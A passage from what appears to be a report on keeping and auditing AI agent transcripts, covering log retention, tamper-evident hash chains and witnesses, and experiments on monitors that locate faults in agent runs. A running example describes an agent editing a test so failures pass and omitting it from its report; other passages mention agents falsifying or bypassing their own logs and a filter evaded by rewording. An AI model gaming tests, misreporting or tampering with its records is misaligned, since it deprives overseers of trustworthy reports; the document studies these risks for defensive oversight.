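The International Testing Agency calls re-testing an extra layer of deterrence, and the IOC keeps its testing plans secret for the same reason, but neither gives a measurement of the effect. Athletes know that the IOC stores samples and that they can lose medals and careers. But re-testing still produced 73 cases from the London Games, which took place three years after the IOC had publicly sanctioned five athletes from the Beijing Games. Some of the London athletes may have believed that no test would ever detect what they took. An AI agent may have nothing comparable to lose,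 for the reasons given in the discussion of deterrence, so the Olympic programme is better evidence for detection than for deterrence.

### Searching old security logs

Attackers can spend months inside a network before anybody notices. When one victim finds them, investigators can publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the address of the attackers' server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Other organisations then search their old logs for the same traces.

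Suppose a firm learns in December that a certain web domain belonged to an attacker. Its logs of domain lookups show that a computer in the accounts department contacted that domain in April. Nobody raised an alarm then because nobody knew the domain was dangerous. The firm now knows which computer to examine first, and that the intruder may have had access for eight months. If it had deleted these logs after 90 days, the search would have found nothing, and the firm could not have told whether it had been attacked.

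The SolarWinds compromise shows how long logs may have to be kept. SolarWinds sells network management software that many US agencies used. A foreign attacker began breaching its networks in September 2019, according to *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The attacker then used the company's software updates to reach its customers. The attack became public in December 2020, 15 months after it began. With one year of logs, SolarWinds could not have traced the first three months of the intrusion. A customer that installed a tainted update in spring 2020 needed about nine months of logs. These are minimum periods, and they don't show how much evidence any agency had lost.

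### The federal rule of 2021

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cited SolarWinds when it set a logging rule for civilian agencies in August 2021. The rule, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), is usually known as M-21-31. It required agencies to keep most kinds of log for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to read. Agencies also had to be able to replay the original logs, send an alert whenever logging stopped unexpectedly, and give logs on request to the FBI and to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

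The rule required agencies to keep records of events for two and a half years, but full packet capture, which is a copy of the network traffic itself, for only 72 hours. An agent's transcript is more like packet capture than an event record, because it contains the content of each exchange as well as the fact that it happened.

OMB graded agencies in four tiers, from 0 (not effective) to 3 (advanced), and gave them two years to reach the top one.

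### The 2023 theft of government email

Shortly before that deadline, a missing log mattered more than a short retention period. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge authentication tokens, which a server accepts as proof that a user has logged in.

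The State Department discovered the theft before Microsoft did. Its security team noticed anomalies on 15 June, and the next day an alert rule it had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, went off several times. The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records each time someone opens an item in a mailbox. According to CISA and the FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), the log showed access by an application that didn't normally read mail there. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft, which then identified the other 21 organisations.

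The MailItemsAccessed log was available only with a premium licence, and CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion. So a customer with a cheaper licence could not have found the intrusion in its own records, even after the two agencies published what to look for. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers include basic audit logs at no extra charge.

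Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had stolen the key and that an attacker had a quantum computer. Nine months after the discovery, it still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key, and its remaining records were not enough to find out.

### What the auditors found

By August 2023, when every agency should have reached tier 3, GAO found that only three of 23 had done so. Another three were at tier 1, and 17 were at tier 0.

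The grades make the failure look somewhat worse than it was, because an agency's grade depended on its weakest system. One agency had met 98% of the requirements for tier 1 and was still at tier 0. The State Department was also at tier 0, two months after its logs had exposed the theft of its email. An overall grade is weak evidence of whether an agency has the particular log an investigation needs.

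Officials at 17 agencies, though, cited a lack of funding or other resources, and one agency estimated that it would need more than nine years to comply without extra money for contractors. Two of the three successful agencies, the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, credited work they had begun before the rule existed.

OMB withdrew its logging rule, M-21-31, in May 2026. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (OMB, 2026) credits the old rule with improving agencies' basic capabilities, but concludes that keeping vast amounts of data "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep at least six months of searchable logs, on which detection tools can run immediately, and one year of retrievable logs, which staff may first have to restore from an archive. The new grading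 scheme gives credit for partial coverage, so an agency's grade can improve before every device in a system complies.

The required period has therefore fallen from 30 months to 12, which is shorter than the 15 months between the first SolarWinds breach and its discovery. OMB's decision is good evidence that long retention was a burden. But OMB gives no figures on how often agencies had used their older logs or what they found in them, so the decision is weak evidence that those logs had little value.

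### From security logs to transcripts

Searching for a known trace should work much the same way with agent transcripts. Suppose researchers discover that a popular web page contained hidden instructions to AI agents for six months. An operator with complete logs can search for the page's address, list every run that opened it, and read what each agent did next. Default event telemetry wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't record which page the agent opened. The State Department team recognised the intrusion by comparing it with the usual traffic, which suggests that it would also help to keep a record of what normal runs look like.

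But security logs don record why an event happened. MailItemsAccessed showed that an unfamiliar application had opened emails, which was enough at first because the main task was to tell an intruder from a legitimate user. The invoice agent was a legitimate user editing files it had permission to edit, so no list of suspicious addresses would catch it. A reviewer has to read the transcript and decide whether the edit was justified.

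That is slower and less certain than matching an address against a list. Security teams' record with log searches therefore gives reason to expect that operators can find known traces in old transcripts. It is much weaker evidence of how well a monitor can recognise misconduct by an agent that had every permission it used.

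## How a log can be shown to be unaltered

If the invoice firm audits its 2026 transcripts in 2028, several parties will have had two years to change them. An intruder might have deleted the entries that show how he got in. The firm's staff might not want a customer's lawyer to read about the rewritten test. The agent may have had permission to write to the folder where the harness kept the log. A transcript that shows no problems is weak evidence unless the auditor can rule out such changes.

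Cryptography can make changes to a file detectable, but it can't prevent them if the person making them controls the machine. Detection also requires somebody else to hold the right piece of information and check the file against it.

### A chain of three entries

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed, public procedure computes from a text of any length. The most common procedure, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

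In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries from the invoice run, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Run the tests; 47 pass and one fails | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Edit the test file | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | Run the tests again; all 48 pass | b402 | 59da |

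The recorder computes the last column from everything else in the row, including the previous hash, so 59da depends on the content of all three entries.

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Edit the invoice module". Its hash becomes, say, e83f, but entry 3 still contains b402. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will see the mismatch, without needing a password or key. Deleting entry 2 or reordering the entries also causes a mismatch.

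But a person who holds the whole file can write e83f into entry 3 and compute a new hash for that entry, 1d77, so that every link matches again. He can leave out entries in the same way. Even on a long log, this takes a computer a few minutes at most.

It is easy to miss that an operator who holds a hash chain can edit an entry and re-seal the chain. The page for *halo-record*, a free package that records what agents do, says that a chain held by the operator proves that nothing was edited, but also says that the operator can delete a bad day's records and re-seal the chain. When brian_kuan presented the package on the forum Hacker News in *Show HN*, a reader asked why the operator couldn't edit an entry and re-seal the chain. In the discussion, the developer agreed that the protection comes from publishing the hashes on a schedule.

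### An outside witness

The remedy is to give the number of entries and the latest hash to a second party, the witness. In the example these are 3 and 59da. Even if the log has 50,000 entries by 2028, an auditor can recompute the chain up to entry 3 and compare the result with 59da. The rebuilt chain gives 1d77, so the auditor knows that someone changed at least one of the first three entries after the witness received the hash.

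The witness needs to store less than 100 bytes each time and learns nothing about the content. It could be a customer, an accountant or a timestamping service, but the auditor has to trust it. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, a witness that the operator runs proves nothing to the operator's customer.

The operator can still rewrite anything recorded since the last hash it sent, so with a daily schedule, up to a day's entries can be changed without detection. It could also stop sending hashes. The package's developer replies that a customer would notice a missed date, but this is true only if the customer is checking for it.

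A witness also can't count an action that nobody recorded. *halo-record* calls its comparison with the witness a "completeness verdict", which is too strong, because the comparison shows only that entries the witness has already counted are still in the log. Finding runs that were never logged requires an independent count of runs.

### Forward integrity

An intruder may break in between two visits to the witness. Bellare and Yee's 1997 report, *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, proposed defending against this with secret keys that change over time.

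Suppose the logging machine starts on Monday with a secret key and gives a copy to a trusted party. It attaches to each entry a tag that only someone with Monday's key can compute. At midnight it hashes the key to get Tuesday's key and erases Monday's. An intruder who takes over the machine on Thursday finds Thursday's key. He can compute Friday's from it but can't run the hash backwards to get Wednesday's, so he can't make valid tags for altered entries from Wednesday. The trusted party can compute every key from the first one to check all the tags. In practice the machine can change keys far more often than once a day.

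*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that requires little computation and also prevents the intruder from reading the earlier entries.

Forward integrity does not protect entries written after the break-in. It also assumes that the machine was running as intended until then and erased its old keys. A dishonest operator could have copied Monday's key before it was erased. Forward integrity therefore suits a firm that worries about intruders, or about an agent that gains control of the logging machine partway through a run. It is of little use in a dispute between the firm and a customer, because the customer has no reason to believe that the firm erased the old keys.

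### Tree-structured logs

An auditor checking one old entry in a hash chain has to work through all the entries between it and a hash he trusts. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* points out that the entry he needs may be years old, with billions of entries added since.

A tree avoids most of this work. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, explains it with a log of four records. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and hashes those two results into a single value, the tree head. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies record 3, the hash of record 4, and the joint hash of records 1 and 2. The auditor computes the tree head from these and compares it with the one he already holds, without seeing the other three records. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for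 a log of 80 million entries needs about 27 hashes.

Crosby and Wallach built a log of this kind in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They report that proving one entry is present in a log of that size might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, but took 3 KB with their prototype. The prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on a single processor core, using the hardware of the time.

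The operator can also prove that today's tree extends last year's without changing it. This matters because an operator could keep two logs, each consistent on its own, and show one to its insurer and the other to a court. If the insurer and the court compare the tree heads they received, the operator cannot produce a proof connecting them.

Crosby and Wallach assume that the operator is dishonest from the start, a harder case than the one Bellare and Yee considered. Their scheme works only if auditors request proofs and pass on the tree heads they receive, and at least one of those auditors is incorruptible. If the operator knows that nobody will check a new entry, it can tamper with that entry without being caught.

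Short proofs are more useful to an outsider who needs to check a single transcript and has no right to see the others. They save little work when a firm rereads its whole archive with a new monitor, because the monitor has to read every transcript anyway. Crosby and Wallach's design also lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, so the rest of the log can remain verifiable under a retention limit.

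### Designs for agent logs in 2026

These methods are in use outside AI. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, produces chained hashes for cloud customers' logs. The versions built for AI agents are much newer.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain with trees. Its recorder writes an entry for each action, covering what the model proposed, the rules and human approvals that authorized it, what ran and what changed. It groups every 100 entries into a tree and publishes a hash for each group to a witness, in this case a public blockchain, which is a ledger that many independent computers keep and no single party can rewrite.

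The researchers tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. It detected none of the forks, in which the operator keeps a second version of the history, but the published hashes exposed all of them. Adding trees to the chain caught every edit and deletion, even without published hashes. This result overstates how well the chain and trees work on their own, because the edits evidently left the other stored hashes unchanged. If an operator had also rebuilt the chain and trees, only the published hashes would have revealed the tampering.

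*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for chained entries. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and drafts expire after six months. The IETF's page for the first version lists this one as an individual submission with no responsible director. The current version, from August 2026, requires systems that are high-risk under EU law to write an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, and expects a second entry afterwards. It also recommends that a party other than the agent's operator run an append-only copy of the log, and that someone compare the two hourly or daily.

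*halo-record* is the only one of the three whose developer, Brian Kuan, offers it as a finished product, although PyPI's *recent updates for halo-record* (2026) dates version 0.1.1 to June.

Kuan told Help Net Security that most adopters are engineers and security researchers trying it out. He hopes to earn money by running a witness service. In the Hacker News discussion, he agreed with a reader that no well-known organisation hosts a witness yet.

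| | Agent Flight Recorder | Agent Audit Trail | halo-record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Research prototype | Draft standard | Package with early users |
| Time to record an entry | 48 microseconds (median) | About 2 milliseconds, with a signature | No figure published |
| Size of an entry | 512 bytes | 500 to 2,000 bytes | No figure published |
| What happens to content | Encrypted in a separate store | Only hashes in the log; a separate store is optional | Hashes and redacted summaries |

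The overhead is small. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe their 48 microseconds as added time, but plain logging took 20 in the same test, so the increase is nearer 28. One entry in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder signs each group of entries when it closes the group. Over a run of 300 steps, the overhead totals roughly a tenth of a second. The main tests used synthetic workloads, though a replay of five real coding runs showed the same pattern with lower times. Sharif's draft does not describe how its benchmarks were run, so its timings are rough guides.

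Publishing hashes for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself, according to projections from measurements on a test network. Most firms don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper where the parties already agree on whom to trust. Their case for a blockchain is strongest when two organisations have a dispute without having chosen a witness beforehand.

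Other proposals are at a similarly early stage. In May, the IETF listed a session on auditing agents, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), as "Proposed". Kühlewind and Birkholz updated another individual draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), in September. For now, a firm that wants its agent logs to be verifiable in 2028 has to choose a format without knowing which one will last.

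### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

If an agent can run commands on the machine that writes its log, it can stop the recorder, feed it false entries or rebuild the chain before the next hash goes to the witness. Agents tried to falsify their own records in July 2026.

Sharif allows an agent to write its own log at the two lowest of five trust levels and recommends a separate recorder with its own signing key at the higher levels. Hood (2026) goes further in another draft and has the log's operator sign every entry, so that an agent can't forge its own trail. This works only if the key stays secret, and a key kept outside an agent's reach can still be stolen, as Microsoft's signing key was.

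The natural place for a recorder is in the harness or in a proxy, a separate program through which all calls to the model pass. *halo-record* instead runs inside the same process as the agent's code. Asked why, brian_kuan said that a proxy can't record the agent's code reading a database or sending an email. He is partly right, because a proxy can record the model's request to send the email and any result the harness returns to the model, but it can't confirm that the email went out as requested. A recorder inside the process can capture more, but an agent that can alter the process can also alter the recorder. A cautious operator could run both and compare their logs.

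Separating the recorder from the agent doesn't by itself stop the firm running the agent from omitting or changing entries. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to do either, but if the firm owns the recorder, the firm's incentives still apply. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, gives part of the job to an independent evidence custodian. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, special hardware that could prove to an outsider that the recorder is running the published code. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, though they don't claim it would make the log complete.

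### An intact entry can still be false

A hash chain with an honest witness shows that an entry has not changed since the witness received its hash, but not that the entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If a faulty test program reports that 48 tests passed when it ran only 40, the chain will preserve the wrong number. It will also preserve a misleading chain of thought, or a final answer that leaves out the edit to the test. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert garbage into their log, and promise only that nobody can hide or change it later.

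*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a signed format for agents' messages and tool calls. Their slides for an IETF meeting include the claim "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". This overstates what a signature proves, which is only that whoever held the key vouched for the record.

A dishonest recorder can also misstate when it wrote an entry, for example by falsely filling in the field in Sharif's format that states whether the entry was written before or after the action. A timestamp from an outside service shows that the entry existed by that time, and getting one takes 50 to 200 milliseconds by the draft's estimate. To check the entry's content, an auditor needs evidence from outside the log. For instance, the site that hosts the invoice firm's code has its own copy of the pull request, so the auditor can compare the changed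 lines with the transcript.

### Hashes without the text

Several of these designs keep content out of the log to protect privacy. In Sharif's format, an entry must not contain raw inputs or outputs. The edit at 09:15:41 would appear as the name of the editing tool, a hash of its arguments and the word "success". A firm that followed the draft exactly could prove in 2028 that this entry was unaltered, but its new monitor would have no content to read, as with default event telemetry.

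Hashes allow searches only for exact matches. If investigators publish the exact text of a malicious web page, an operator can hash it and look for the same hash in its old log entries. The search fails if the text differs by even one character, or if the recorder packaged it differently before hashing. Investigators cannot use hashes to answer questions of judgement, such as whether an edit was justified.

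The Flight Recorder comes closer to what a retroactive audit needs. It encrypts each entry with its own key, stores the encrypted content separately, and puts hashes in the chain. An operator can give an investigator the keys to three entries out of a thousand, and the investigator can check the decrypted text against the chain. Destroying keys can also help meet a duty to erase personal data. An audit of the whole archive needs all the keys, so the firm would have to trust the new monitor with all the content or run it inside its own systems.

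Even this design omits the chain of thought. Bindschaedler and colleagues give privacy, intellectual property and possible contractual bans as reasons, and add that reasoning traces vary between providers. In the invoice run, the log would therefore lack the agent's stated reason for editing the test. Birkholz and colleagues include reasoning traces in their format, so it suits later audits better if operators can obtain the traces and are allowed to keep them.

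The log's content also has to survive. If the firm loses the encrypted store and has no other copy, the published hashes still prove that a log existed, but its text can't be recovered from them. A firm that plans to audit in 2028 therefore needs backups of both the transcripts and their decryption keys.

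## Experiments: how well monitors find faults in transcripts

An operator who wants to audit old transcripts needs to know how many faults a monitor catches and how often it flags harmless work. Researchers measure both by testing monitors on transcripts whose faults are already known.

Researchers start with a fixed set of transcripts and label each one. The simplest label records whether the run did harm. More detailed labels identify the step where the run went wrong and, if several agents worked together, the agent responsible. The monitor reads the transcripts without the labels, and the researchers compare its answers with the labels.

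The detection rate is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags. It means little without the false alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged every transcript would have a perfect detection rate. Tests of how well a monitor locates faults count how often it picks the exact labelled step, and some also count how often it comes within a few steps.

In most tests of fault location, the monitor must find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the run succeed. If the invoice agent's edit to the test hid a real failure, the edit at 09:15:41 would be labeled the decisive error, because the false claim in the final answer resulted from it.

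### A rule-based gate before the AI reader

Having an AI model check every action uses a lot of tokens. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) put a lightweight filter, which they call a gate, in front of the AI auditor.

The gate consists of fixed rules and uses no AI when it runs. A single-event rule checks only the action the agent is about to take, for example a shell command that contains certain words. A sequence rule also requires a match earlier in the transcript, for example when the agent receives sensitive data before sending a message. When a rule fires, the auditor receives the task, the agent's most recent records (including its reasoning) and a description of the rule. The auditor then labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run.

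In live use, the framework stops the agent before the flagged action, so this would be blocking review. The main experiment instead replayed old transcripts and showed the auditor only what came before each action.

An AI model wrote most of the rules. The researchers began with a single rule, which sent the auditor every action that could change something or send information out, and a generic prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was also the auditor, then looked at harmful runs the system had missed and harmless runs it had flagged, and rewrote the rules and the prompt together. The researchers kept a new version only if it raised this score:

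*J* = detection rate − false alarm rate − 0.1 × (tokens per run ÷ tokens per run at the start)

*J* rose from 0.475 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.325 at the start to 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.046 = 0.829 after five rounds. Halving the initial token use would raise *J* as much as increasing detection by five percentage points.

The transcripts came from OpenAgentSafety, a public set of 356 workplace tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. The agents were Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models, so a newer model read the work of older ones, much as in a retroactive audit. Each run had two labels, one from a program that checked the final state of the files and systems and one from GPT-4.1. Zhang, Yang and Xu kept the 303 runs on which both labels agreed that the agent had either completed an unsafe action or stayed safe. This makes the labels more reliable but removes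 the ambiguous runs that an auditor would find hardest.

They tuned the system on 80 runs, checked it on another 74 and tested it on 149 runs of unseen tasks. Of the test runs, 81 were harmful and 68 harmless.

| What the AI auditor reads | Detection rate | False alarm rate | AI readings per run | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
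| Actions chosen by the tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69% but caught 59 harmful runs instead of 66. False alarms fell from eight runs to four, a difference small enough to be chance. On the 33 harmless runs of the earlier check, the tuned system raised eight false alarms (24.2%), so the false alarm rate of 5.9% is probably too optimistic.

Ten harmful runs were caught only by the auditor that read everything. In five of them, the tuned system read the relevant actions but judged them too mildly. In the other five, the gate let through the action that revealed the harm. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the log recorded by element number without the button's text, so no rule could have identified what the agent had clicked. Logging the text might have allowed the system to catch those two runs.

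Anthropic's safety filters sometimes blocked the auditor from reading a transcript, usually one with harmful content, and the researchers counted each of these refusals as a detection. Of the 59 detections, 14 rest on a refusal alone, and without them the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. In one case the filter blocked a task that asked for screenshots "silently" every few seconds, then let the request through once the researchers removed that word. Treating a refusal as an alarm makes sense when the alternative is to let the action go ahead, but in an audit of old logs it leaves a transcript unread, with no explanation of what might be wrong.

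The paper reports the number of readings and tokens but not the delay. If each reading took four seconds, the average wait per run would fall from 33 seconds to 9.

Zhang, Yang and Xu also built two small multi-agent systems. In one, an outside attacker tried to obtain a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent tried to get a database destroyed. With or without the gate, the auditor caught all ten attacks in each system and flagged none of the ten harmless runs. The gate cut token use by more than 80%. These results are encouraging but weak, because a monitor that catches three-quarters of attacks would still catch ten out of ten about once in 18 tries, and the harmless runs included no sensitive but legitimate work that might have set off a false alarm.

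A gate tuned on known kinds of harm will tend to miss new kinds. Blocking review can't catch the missed harm later, but an operator with complete logs can write new rules and run them over everything the old gate let through.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A reviewer still has a lot to read when a monitor flags a 300-step transcript, so a second group of tests measures whether the monitor can point to the right step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the field's standard test set. It consists of failed runs by teams of AI agents, in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method in 2025 named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

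*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores, which are much higher: 72.3% for identifying the agent at fault and 52.7% for the exact step of the error. The method first maps which steps used the results of earlier steps. It then picks out suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and asks a model which correction would have saved the run. In one transcript, an agent retrieved a table of the year's top films at step 12. At step 16 another agent compared it with a second ranking and left out one film, and at step 19 the team answered that five films appeared on both lists, when the correct answer was six. The table from step 12 contained the missing film, so the error lay in the comparison, and the method correctly chose step 16.

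Tracing the links between steps seems to matter more than shortlisting suspect steps. The method's shortlist included the right step in 83.2% of cases. When Deng and colleagues removed the links but kept the same shortlist, the exact-step score fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

| Test set | Failed runs | Faults | Average length in steps | Newest exact-step score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When | 184 | Natural | 22 | 52.7% |
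| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | Planted | 7.5 | 80.3%, on 300 text runs |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | Natural | 156 | 24.1% |

The last row comes from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which collected long runs from coding, travel planning, web browsing and other work. Half of the decisive errors in these runs occurred at least 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook the price of one night's lodging for the price of two nights. Later agents checked the budget and corrected a different mistake, but left the lodging figure unchanged.

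The best method on these runs splits the transcript into segments, uses summaries to choose candidate steps, then returns to the original text. It also looks up the instruction an agent was following to decide whether the agent made the error or inherited it. It finds the exact step in 24.1% of runs and comes within five steps in 37.4%. It names the responsible agent in 51.1%, only 10.8 points more than always guessing the agent most often at fault for each type of task, which would score 40.3%.

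Transcript length is probably part of the difficulty. On Who&When, Deng and colleagues' score falls from 52.7% to 17.2% for transcripts of 33 to 130 steps. In *LongRCA Bench*, all six methods do best on the shortest transcripts, but scores don't fall steadily after that, and the longer groups contain a different mix of tasks. These results therefore don't reliably show how much accuracy falls with each added step. Scores on long runs are still likely to be nearer 20% than 80%.

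Another test set, TRAIL, allows for more than one fault in a run. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), it has 148 transcripts containing 841 errors (nearly six per transcript), each labelled with its type, evidence and severity. This is closer to an auditor's task, since a run with only one decisive error can still have other faults.

### Planted faults, disputed labels and runs that seemed to succeed

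Monitors score highest on Who&When Pro, whose faults are artificial. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers took successful runs, changed one step in each, and kept the result only if the run then failed. They therefore know exactly where each fault is, with more certainty than is possible for a natural failure. But a planted fault may stand out from the surrounding text in a way that an agent's own mistake doesn't. The files may also reveal where the fault is. *BLADE* (2026), which tests a monitor on both planted and natural faults, removes the background data that would show the location of each planted one.

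The gap between 80.3% and 52.7% may be partly due to length, because the planted runs are about a third as long. Either way, an operator shouldn't expect a score on planted faults to hold for its own archive.

Natural faults have less certain labels. For *LongRCA Bench*, 22 graduate students in computer science read the transcripts. When two of them labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Experts then settled the disagreements and removed 60 runs, some because they remained ambiguous. A monitor's 24.1% looks less poor given this disagreement, because some of its "wrong" answers may be ones that a careful person would also give.

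*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that models seem bad at finding faults largely because the tests accept only one. This is plausible for the invoice run, where one reviewer might blame the edit to the test and another might blame the instruction to run the tests before opening a pull request. It is less convincing where the answer is factual, as with the missing film. For an audit, a monitor that gives a reviewer three plausible steps with reasons may be good enough.

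These three test sets contain only failed runs, so the monitor doesn't have to detect whether anything went wrong. This is a more serious limitation for auditors. The invoice agent's run ended with 48 passing tests, so a collection of failed runs would have left it out. An auditor has to find such runs among millions that did succeed, and a test with no harmless transcripts can't measure false alarms.

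Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, tested monitors on both faulty and harmless runs. The monitor reads a run step by step and must raise an alarm when the decisive error occurs, without seeing later steps. They trained a small model to do this on about 2,000 transcripts, then used other transcripts to compare it with larger models not trained for the task. The small model found the exact step in 59.5% of faulty runs and raised false alarms on 2.4% of harmless ones. The best of the larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found the exact step in 54.0% of faulty runs but raised false alarms on 43.2% of harmless ones.

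These figures somewhat favour the trained model because its training data and the test data came from the same process, in which the researchers planted some faults and AI judges voted on where the others were. On Who&When, which it hadn't seen, it scored 57.7% for identifying the exact step, against 38.1% for GPT-4.1. However, those percentages match 15 out of 26 and 16 out of 42, which suggests that each model was scored only on the runs it had flagged. If so, GPT-4.1 found one more fault than the trained model but flagged 16 more runs.

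### Does a stronger model find more in the same transcripts?

The main reason to keep logs for years is the expectation that future monitors will find faults that today's monitors miss. A clean test of this would run successive generations of one leading model on the same transcripts, with the same prompt, and count the faults each one finds. None of these studies does this, but several come close.

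In *LongRCA Bench*, five models read a subset of 200 transcripts. The table compares putting the whole transcript in a single prompt with the segment-by-segment method described above.

| Model | Exact step, single prompt | Exact step, segment method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 31.5% |
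| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 30.0% |

With a single prompt, the choice of model makes a large difference. With the better method, the small Qwen model is still far behind, but the other four are within 4.5 points of each other. That is nine of the 200 transcripts, which could easily be chance. A cheaper model with the better method also beats GPT-5.6 Sol with a single prompt, by 27% to 17%. The researchers warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, and the five models come from four developers, so it doesn't compare generations either.

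Deng and colleagues found the same pattern on Who&When with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Their exact-step score changed by less than four points when they switched models, but by more than 34 points when they replaced a single prompt with their own method.

They also reran the three reading methods of 2025 with these newer models, which gives a rough comparison over time. Reading the whole transcript at once identifies the right agent in about 62% of runs but the exact step in only 15% to 18%. Binary search, in which the model repeatedly picks the half of the transcript that contains the error, finds the exact step in 32% to 38%. Compared with the 14.2% of 2025, this looks like progress for binary search and very little for reading the whole transcript. The two papers may have differed in prompts and scoring, so a difference of a few points isn't meaningful.

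*AgentForesight* comes closest to a controlled comparison, with results for two generations of small Qwen models. Its main score combines how many faults a model located exactly with how many of its alarms were right. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.1 and Qwen3-8B scored 28.4. The newer model did about twice as well on mathematics and more than twice as well on general agent tasks, but it scored lower on coding, 27.9 against 38.2. Qwen3-32B, four times as large, scored slightly lower overall than Qwen3-8B. The specially trained monitor, built from Qwen2.5-7B, scored 66.4.

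*FALAT* (2026) concludes that larger models alone don't reliably solve the problem. It reports that small models almost never find the faulty step. The best model without a special method, Claude Sonnet 4, found it in 38.8% of the automatically generated runs in Who&When and in 18.9% of those from hand-built systems.

Stronger models tend to find more faults, though the gains level off among the best models and a weaker model occasionally does better. The gains from better reading methods and special training are larger and better documented. This means an operator can get more out of an old archive without waiting for a new model, but it also makes the size of the future gain hard to predict. The option calculation above assumed an even chance that monitors would go from finding none of ten hidden cases to finding six. These experiments neither confirm nor refute that figure, because they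 mostly measure how well a monitor locates ordinary mistakes in runs known to have failed, while the auditor wants to know how many serious cases the last monitor missed altogether.

An operator can measure for itself how well monitors find faults. It could set aside a few hundred transcripts that people have read carefully, including harmless ones, and run each new monitor on them before paying to reread the whole archive. These transcripts must stay out of the monitor's training data, or a higher score may only mean that the monitor has memorized them.

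On Who&When, models that read the whole transcript at once named the agent at fault more often than models that went through it step by step (about 62% to 45%), but they found the exact step less often (about 16% to 24%). It therefore seems sensible for a later reviewer with the full record to read it all at once to decide whether something is wrong, then go through it step by step to find where.

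### A hundred serious cases in ten million transcripts

Test sets contain roughly equal numbers of good and bad runs, or only bad ones. In a real archive, serious cases may be so rare that even a very good monitor produces mostly false alerts.

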